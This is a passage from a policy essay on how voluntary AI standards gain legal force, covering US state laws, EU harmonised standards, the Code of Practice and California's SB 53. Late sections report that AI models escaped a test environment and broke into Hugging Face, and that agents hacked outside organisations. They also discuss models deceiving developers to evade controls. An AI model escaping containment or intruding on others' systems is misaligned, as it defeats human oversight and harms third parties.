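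The Texas law is narrower than lawyers often suggest when they describe it as a similar defence for companies that follow the framework. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* shields a company from liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as through a complaint, adversarial testing or following a state agency's guidelines. None of these requires the company to use NIST's framework. The framework matters only if the company finds the violation through an internal review, in which case it must "substantially" comply with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

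This defence may not protect companies much. Texas mainly prohibits intentional acts, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. An internal review might catch an employee who intended to discriminate, but executives already know their own intent. Texas also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows any framework, and gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Those provisions probably protect companies more than the reference to NIST does. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a company fails to fix and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it cannot fix.

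The Texas law cites the "most recent version" of the profile, the kind of wording that Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected in a law on injured workers. A challenge to the Texas law would be weaker because NIST is a public agency and the law also accepts other frameworks. Still, if the White House tells NIST to rewrite the profile, the conditions for using the defence in Texas will change without a vote there.

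Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a single short section, requires a deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". This is late, because the system may already be running a power station or a waterworks by then. In writing the policy, the deployer must consider NIST's framework, an ISO standard (numbered 4200 in the code, evidently a misprint for 42001) or another recognised framework. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. A company could read NIST's framework, reject most of it and still claim to have considered it, though it would have to defend its policy as reasonable.

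California and New York instead require large AI developers to publish how they use outside standards. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would go further than Texas by protecting developers from product liability suits if they test their systems in line with industry best practice and file a data sheet with the attorney general. Injured people would lose claims they could otherwise bring.

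### Why Colorado repealed its law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Polis then set up a working group to revise it. Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session, and the governor called a special session that summer partly to try again. Legislators then moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

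Industry had campaigned against the law from the beginning, arguing mainly that it was complex and expensive to follow. In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) proposed replacing the law entirely and dropped every reference to outside standards. In April, the AI company xAI sued to block the original law, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement while the case continued, and a federal judge made the agreement a court order on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

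FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that a replacement bill then appeared on 1 May, passed both houses by 9 May and became law on 14 May. No company ever had to comply with the original duties, so Colorado produced no evidence about whether a mandatory risk programme reduces discrimination or what it costs.

The new law starts on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's challenge could still delay it. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps decide matters such as a job, a loan or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Only the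 attorney general can enforce these rights.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group, objects that the state dropped the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from a law firm, expects many companies to keep following frameworks anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to fault and stops either from shifting it to the other by contract, so both have a reason to test their systems and keep records. Goodwin's expectation is plausible for large companies with lawyers, but the framework is voluntary again, and a small landlord or employer may never hear of it.

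The repeal is weak evidence that businesses disliked NIST's framework in particular, because the lawsuit was mainly about the rules on discrimination and the complaints about cost covered the whole law. But the politics were very different from those of the boiler code. Boiler makers were tired of building for many different state laws, so they paid for a society that lobbied states to adopt ASME's rules. In 2026 an AI company could hope for no state AI laws instead of uniform ones, because the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

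### The precedent of the Cybersecurity Framework

Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces how an earlier voluntary NIST framework, the Cybersecurity Framework, acquired legal force. NIST issued it in 2014 after a presidential order. Congress confirmed NIST's role that year but kept the framework voluntary.

Federal agencies already had officials responsible for computer security and inspectors general who audited them every year. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the audit questions around the framework's five functions. Agencies therefore had to answer questions in the framework's terms a year before President Trump ordered them to use it in 2017. His order gave them 90 days to report how they were managing cyber risks and putting the framework into practice. An agency with a poor report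 risked losing part of its technology budget.

The framework then spread to companies through government contracts. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states later gave organisations an affirmative defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programmes followed the framework or a similar standard. These defences can defeat a private lawsuit, which makes them more useful to a company than the ones Colorado and Texas wrote for AI, which apply only when the attorney general sues.

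Liu thinks the government could do the same for AI by using its power as a customer, and contrasts the framework with the consumer privacy rights that the Obama administration proposed in 2012. Those also began as voluntary principles, but the government was not a major customer of the companies and had no spending to withhold from them. It needed a new statute to make the principles binding, and no member of Congress sponsored the draft.

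The comparison explains well how a voluntary document becomes binding, but it doesn't establish that the document works. The article gives no figures on whether breaches became rarer or less serious at agencies after 2017, or in states that offered the defence. The defence may also leave people to bear the loss themselves when a company with a compliant programme loses their data.

Compliance is easier to check in cybersecurity than in AI safety. A company can verify that it has installed an update or that staff need a second password to log in. Auditors have fewer settled ways to determine whether an AI model might help somebody make a weapon, or might behave differently when nobody is testing it.

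### Choi's criticism and the case for process

*NIST's Software Un-Standards*, by the law professor Bryan Choi (2024), argues that legislators who want to reward compliance with NIST's frameworks are wrong to trust them. The frameworks "disavow concrete metrics or outcomes" and ask for voluntary participation. Choi traces this approach to the 1970s and 1980s, when NIST tried to write federal software standards and later reversed course. In this account, those efforts failed because of problems in software development that persist. Developers work in very different ways, and any single standard of care would have to accommodate that variety.

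The best defence of leaving out numbers is NIST's own explanation. If nobody knows how to measure a risk, a made-up threshold could give false comfort, and companies would work towards the number instead of reducing the risk. A process also suits a field that changes quickly, since an organisation can apply the same steps to a new kind of system. Liu similarly argues that voluntary rules let governments and companies learn before anyone writes binding ones.

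The history of the boiler industry partly supports this. Insurers spent decades inspecting boilers and recording defects before ASME wrote its code, and engineers used their records to help work out what went wrong. But the insurers saw thousands of boilers belonging to different owners and published much of what they found. A company that follows NIST's framework can keep its test results private, so its competitors and the public may learn nothing from them.

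Neither Choi nor NIST thinks that anyone has a good universal measure of software safety. They disagree about how much legal protection a company should get for following a process in the meantime, and Choi has the stronger case. The steamboat law of 1838 required inspections without saying what inspectors should look for, and economic historians found no effect on explosions. A framework without thresholds can still be good advice, but a legislature that makes following it a complete defence takes away an injured person's claim without knowing whether the process prevents injuries.

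Choi's argument also has a weakness. If software is too varied for a universal standard, rejecting process frameworks leaves courts to judge each developer's care case by case, with expert witnesses on both sides. NIST's framework would at least give courts a common list of questions. It would work better as evidence for a jury to weigh than as a test that decides the case on its own.

### What an enforcer can check

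Some failures to follow a process are easy to prove. If Montana requires a risk policy and the operator has none, the state can prove the violation without an expert. A regulator can also compare dates to see whether a company tested a system before releasing it or wrote the report afterwards.

A company's own promises are enforceable if they are specific. Suppose a lender writes that it will stop using a model if its error rate for one group of applicants exceeds the rate for another by five percentage points. An investigator with access to the records can check whether the gap got that large and whether the lender stopped. If the lender writes only that it will monitor for bias and respond appropriately, the investigator has almost nothing to check. Both promises are consistent with NIST's framework, which recommends that organisations evaluate bias and document the results, so a company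 that fears enforcement has good reason to choose the vaguer one.

Texas lets a company avoid a lawsuit by stating in writing that it has fixed a violation and changed its policies to prevent another. If the statement is false, the company faces a separate penalty. To investigate a complaint, the Texas attorney general can ask for the measures a company uses to evaluate its system and the system's known limitations. For several other subjects, including the system's purpose and its safeguards after release, the law mentions only "a high-level description", but the attorney general can also request other documents that are reasonably necessary.

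Proving that a process was inadequate is much harder. A Montana judge deciding whether a policy was "reasonable" would need to know how much risk is acceptable at a waterworks, which NIST's framework leaves to the operator. A Texas judge would have to decide how much of the Generative AI Profile amounts to substantial compliance, although NIST wrote the profile as suggestions to choose from. Both judges would probably hear from experts the parties had paid. The framework recommends that regular assessments involve someone other than the system's main developers. That person may be another employee and, unlike the boiler inspectors who worked for a boiler's owner, does not have to pass a state examination.

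A legislature could solve part of this problem by setting the risk tolerance itself. NIST's framework allows for this, since organisations using it are supposed to follow any existing legal limits on risk. The legislature would specify how often a system may fail, or what it must be able to do in an emergency, and the company would use the framework to meet those requirements.

Montana nearly adopted such a rule. The original bill required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of critical infrastructure and return it to people within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. An inspector could have tested this by asking the operator to do it and timing how long it took. The legislature removed the requirement but kept the duty to write a policy.

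## European AI standards and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985 the European Union has divided product regulation between legislators and private standards bodies. Legislators set "essential requirements", meaning the results a product must achieve, and the standards bodies write the technical detail. American states mostly adopted codes that already existed, whereas the EU orders standards to fit a particular law. This gives officials more say over what the standards cover, but a law's deadline can arrive before the standards are ready. The EU ran into this problem with the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

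### From request to presumption

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, bring together national bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The request lists the legal requirements that need standards and sets a deadline. A technical committee drafts each standard, with an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. The national bodies invite public comments during the enquiry stage, then normally hold a formal vote. Finally, the Commission checks the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

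*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that this citation shifts the burden of evidence, although a company that follows the standard still has to comply with the law. Without a standard, a company selling software that ranks job applicants has to devise its own tests for accuracy and persuade the authorities that they are good enough. With a cited standard, it can show that it followed the prescribed methods. An authority that still objects would have to find a fault in the standard or in how the company applied it.

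Following the standard remains optional, but the AI experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* think most firms cannot realistically do without the presumption. For most high-risk AI systems, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the standard may be the only detailed text from outside the company that anyone checks the product against before it goes on sale.

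If a cited standard proves inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What the AI Act needs from standards

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a Code of Practice.

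The Act leaves many of these duties vague. For instance, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the Act as the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as which chemicals a toy may contain. A standard on bias must either set how much unequal treatment is tolerable or leave that decision to the company.

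CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its formal request for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it with a revised one in 2025.

The work was technically difficult. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so two laboratories may get different results from the same test. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could also be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that specify methods and records, and separate standards that set thresholds for each sector. This is sensible, but companies will have to choose many of the thresholds themselves until the sector standards exist.

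JTC 21 also lost more than a year to a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. An expert on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. But the European Commission ruled that it did not meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission explained in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using ISO's definition could weigh harm to job applicants against its own profits. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

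### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

JTC 21 missed the Commission's August 2025 deadline for the standards. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts that February and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European trade union confederation produces with a JTC 21 task group, reports that the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies might be stalling to keep the work at ISO. They offered no direct evidence, and the difficulty of the subject could explain much of the delay.

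In October 2025 the two bodies' technical boards shortened the procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on these drafts before the public enquiry. A draft that passed the enquiry could become a standard without a formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

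National bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry stage. But if the draft passes, the shorter European procedure postpones changes until the next edition, even when the committee accepts the comment requesting them. If a consumer group finds a mistake in the draft, the faulty text may therefore give companies a presumption of conformity until that edition appears. The problem in the American process was different, since committees could ignore public comments.

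*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the main drafts and reports that only EN 18286 had been through public enquiry by early 2026. EN 18286 was also the first to gain legal effect.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Enquiry closed in January 2026; approved in June; cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Working draft in early 2026, after a review of more than 400 requests for reconsideration |
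| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Enquiry planned for January 2026, but still a working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Enquiry planned for February 2026, but still a working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Redrafted after a Commission review in late 2025; working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Working draft in early 2026 |
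| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | Working draft in early 2026, after the working group appealed for more contributions |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but there is no presumption that its product is accurate or unbiased. The drafts on accuracy, bias and cybersecurity are harder to write because they need tests that different laboratories can repeat. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

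Even the finished standards may mostly regulate procedure, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

### The law waits for the standards

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards and other support were available. Under that plan, the date the law's duties took effect would have depended partly on a private committee's progress.

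The EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to the law firm Cooley, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley gives the late standards as the main reason for the 16-month delay.

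A standard is supposed to be an optional way of meeting a legal duty, but the lack of one postponed the duty for every provider, including those willing to use their own methods. The postponement also gives companies that don't want these duties a reason to delay the standards, which they can try to do by sending employees to the committee that writes them. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 delayed the work for this reason. Because the dates are fixed, another postponement would need new legislation, but companies have now seen legislators agree to one.

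The later dates will also leave more old systems outside the rules. According to Cooley, if a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. American states, by contrast, lowered the permitted pressure of old boilers as they aged. AI providers may lose their exemption sooner because they update their products often. But the rule gives them a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would improve safety.

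Article 41 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to write "common specifications", which can take the place of missing or inadequate standards. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it was not planning any but might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

### Standards as part of EU law

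In 2016 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Private bodies write the standards, but they do so at the Commission's request, and citation in the Official Journal gives the standards legal effects. The Court expected the Commission to monitor the drafting closely and check the final text.

The Commission responded by tightening its procedures. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved citations to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. For AI, it also registered seven officials as observers on JTC 21, where they explain the law but cannot vote, and decided to assess the standards itself. It had previously used the consultancy EY for such work, but EY has staff on JTC 21 and clients in the industry.

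Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit behind several of the American copyright cases, and another group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the two groups, holding that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed those interests. Unlike the American cases, which concerned who may copy an adopted standard, this one concerned the public's right to obtain documents from an EU institution.

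The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose a standard once the Official Journal has cited it, but argues that a draft has no legal effect. On this view, the public gained a right to read EN 18286 in October 2026 but still has no right to see the minutes or the experts' contributions. The Commission says releasing such papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The two bodies accept that the ruling limits their control over finished standards, but tell members not to share working documents with outsiders.

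People can comment on a draft through their national standards body during the enquiry. DIN (2026) lists the draft of EN 18286 in German and English at prices from €149.80. But the committee has settled most of the text before the enquiry begins, and the draft does not show which company proposed a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. It added people whom others had described as members, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages, for a total of 143.

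Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies (together 55 per cent). Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google, but Corporate Europe Observatory itself counted one current employee and two who had recently left.

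The search missed at least a quarter of the experts, since the Commission said that more than 200 had registered. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants might mention it to attract clients, while civil servants might have less reason to. That would make the corporate share look too high.

In January 2025 the Commission agreed that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, which began in March 2025. According to the Commission, the survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

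The two counts may differ because the membership changed between them or because people were classified differently. Someone listed as an independent expert in the survey could be listed as a consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave no response rate. Neither count is good enough to establish whether industry has a majority.

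A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National delegations cast the votes, and a multinational can join the standards body of each country where it has an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make similar points and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members of the national AI committee came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, though a head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed.

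The EU funds groups that are under-represented in standards work, whereas the American cases had no such public funding. It pays about €4.2 million a year to four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, for their work on standards of all kinds. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness group. The four organisations can argue for changes in the working groups but cannot vote on the final standards.

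The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence about capture than either count. Large companies wanted the international standard adopted but failed because some of the committee's experts objected and the Commission refused to accept it for this purpose. Still, the companies had helped set the starting point, since a Microsoft employee edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject.

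### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make the committee's minutes public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

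The Commission replied that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a good argument against copying the conflict rule but not against disclosure, since JTC 21 could keep every industry expert and still publish who employs them. About disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

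In her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public should have access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what powers the Commission had to demand more openness.

In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that it had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. She nevertheless encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit, so the decision covers only the Commission's conduct and doesn't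 settle whether JTC 21 is balanced.

### Whether the Commission should write contested standards

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, want to limit which standards private bodies write. CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI would still write standards that make products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting and issue common specifications where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects, or where the subject is politically contested. Yeung saw the missed August 2025 deadline as an opportunity to do this for AI.

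Their argument is strongest for a standard on bias. How often hiring software may wrongly reject women compared with men is a political choice, and voters have some influence over the Commission but none over JTC 21. Common specifications might also have made the postponement unnecessary.

However, the Commission would need many of the same experts, and it blamed the delays on a shortage of them. Companies would lobby the Commission instead, as they did while the EU was negotiating the Act. It would also be hard to sort the standards into two groups, because even the logs required by a seemingly technical standard may determine whether a rejected applicant can prove discrimination. Yeung and Shaw leave the detailed criteria to further work. It might be simpler for the Commission to set the limits and the committee to write tests of whether a system meets them.

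The Commission proposed a more modest reform in October 2026, which the Parliament and the member states still have to agree to. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, put standards developed under EU law in free online repositories, and strengthen the duty to include civil society. The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the Commission's first request to its citation, but still missed the AI Act's original deadline.

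## How developers' own frontier safety frameworks became enforceable

The EU's delayed standards mostly concern specific uses of AI, such as in hiring software and medical devices. For the most capable general-purpose models, legislators built on documents that AI developers had already written for themselves.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each consists largely of conditional promises. If tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the developer has to add certain safeguards before releasing it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the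 threshold for helping someone make weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Nobody could enforce these promises, and a company that broke one risked only its reputation.

California made publishing a safety framework a legal duty in September 2025. In the law, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), the legislature noted that the major developers had already made this "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislature later used almost the same words. Both laws left out the strongest of the Seoul promises. A developer has to explain how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model, but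 it has to hold one back only if its own framework requires it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not prescribe a method. Until harmonised standards exist for these models, companies can use a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

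A company that signs the safety and security chapter must write a framework much like those of 2023 and send it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. It must examine four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it must report its test results and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company still sets the level of risk it will accept, but it has to justify that level to the office. It also agrees to protect the model from theft, to use outside evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents, within two days if one disrupts critical infrastructure.

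Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies have to show compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories also expected smaller fines. A company can withdraw its signature at any time but must still comply with the Act.

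The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The Hydrolevel case showed how much can depend on who answers questions about a text, so it helps that a public body chairs the taskforce.

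### Whether developers had privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, argues that large developers weakened the code during drafting. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but only model providers were invited to special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Other participants could not unmute themselves in meetings and submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where the questions competed for votes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled that officials told them then that only minor changes were possible.

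The investigation also found that the three consultancies helping the AI Office had business ties to model providers. Wavestone, for instance, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem.

The Commission had not answered the two groups' questions when they published their findings in spring 2025. Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission that January, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Other organisations did outnumber developers, but the workshops gave developers much better access to the people writing the text.

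The best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk instead of one every provider must assess. The third draft made that change. The experts may have found the argument convincing, but the companies also had leverage because signing was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and a code that no large developer signed would have achieved little. Home builders had similar leverage over the International Code Council. Meta refused to sign even after the experts softened the text.

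### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before these powers took effect, the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

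The first test came quickly, when OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

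On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

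By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test. Much of the Act applies to models on the market, and a developer could argue that an unreleased one falls outside it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act was designed for conventional AI systems and leaves providers of agents too much discretion.

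### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. They must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

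The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain in general terms what it removed and why.

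The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees who report dangers or violations, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company was ignoring its framework would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

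Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow: an incident qualifies only if the theft of a model or loss of control over it causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk results in harm, or a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell the state about the break-in at Hugging Face.

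SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill required yearly independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of computing costs for a first violation. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

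### Who decides what the industry's consensus is

One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not define "industry-consensus best practices" or make anyone responsible for identifying them. Fryc found that other states' frontier bills also do not name particular standards. A New York bill on automated decisions would let the attorney general decide which standards qualify, but most bills leave the question open.

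In practice, the developer is the first to decide which practices count. It could describe an outside standard, explain why it rejects that standard, and probably still meet this part of the law. If the attorney general sued, a court would have to decide whether the description was adequate, but the law doesn't list practices for the court to use. New York's law requires the description to be "in detail", and a new state office can make rules to implement that law, so the office may eventually specify which practices count.

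The most likely source of such practices is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has published reports on what a safety framework should contain, how to test for dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use. Its members know as much about these subjects as anyone, and a shared method would make their test results easier to compare.

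But the forum's members are all companies that develop frontier models, so it lacks the balance of interests that the White House's definition of a consensus standard requires. Even ASME's first boiler committee included an insurance engineer and two professors. If the forum's members agreed that a safety test was too expensive, that could count as an industry consensus under SB 53.

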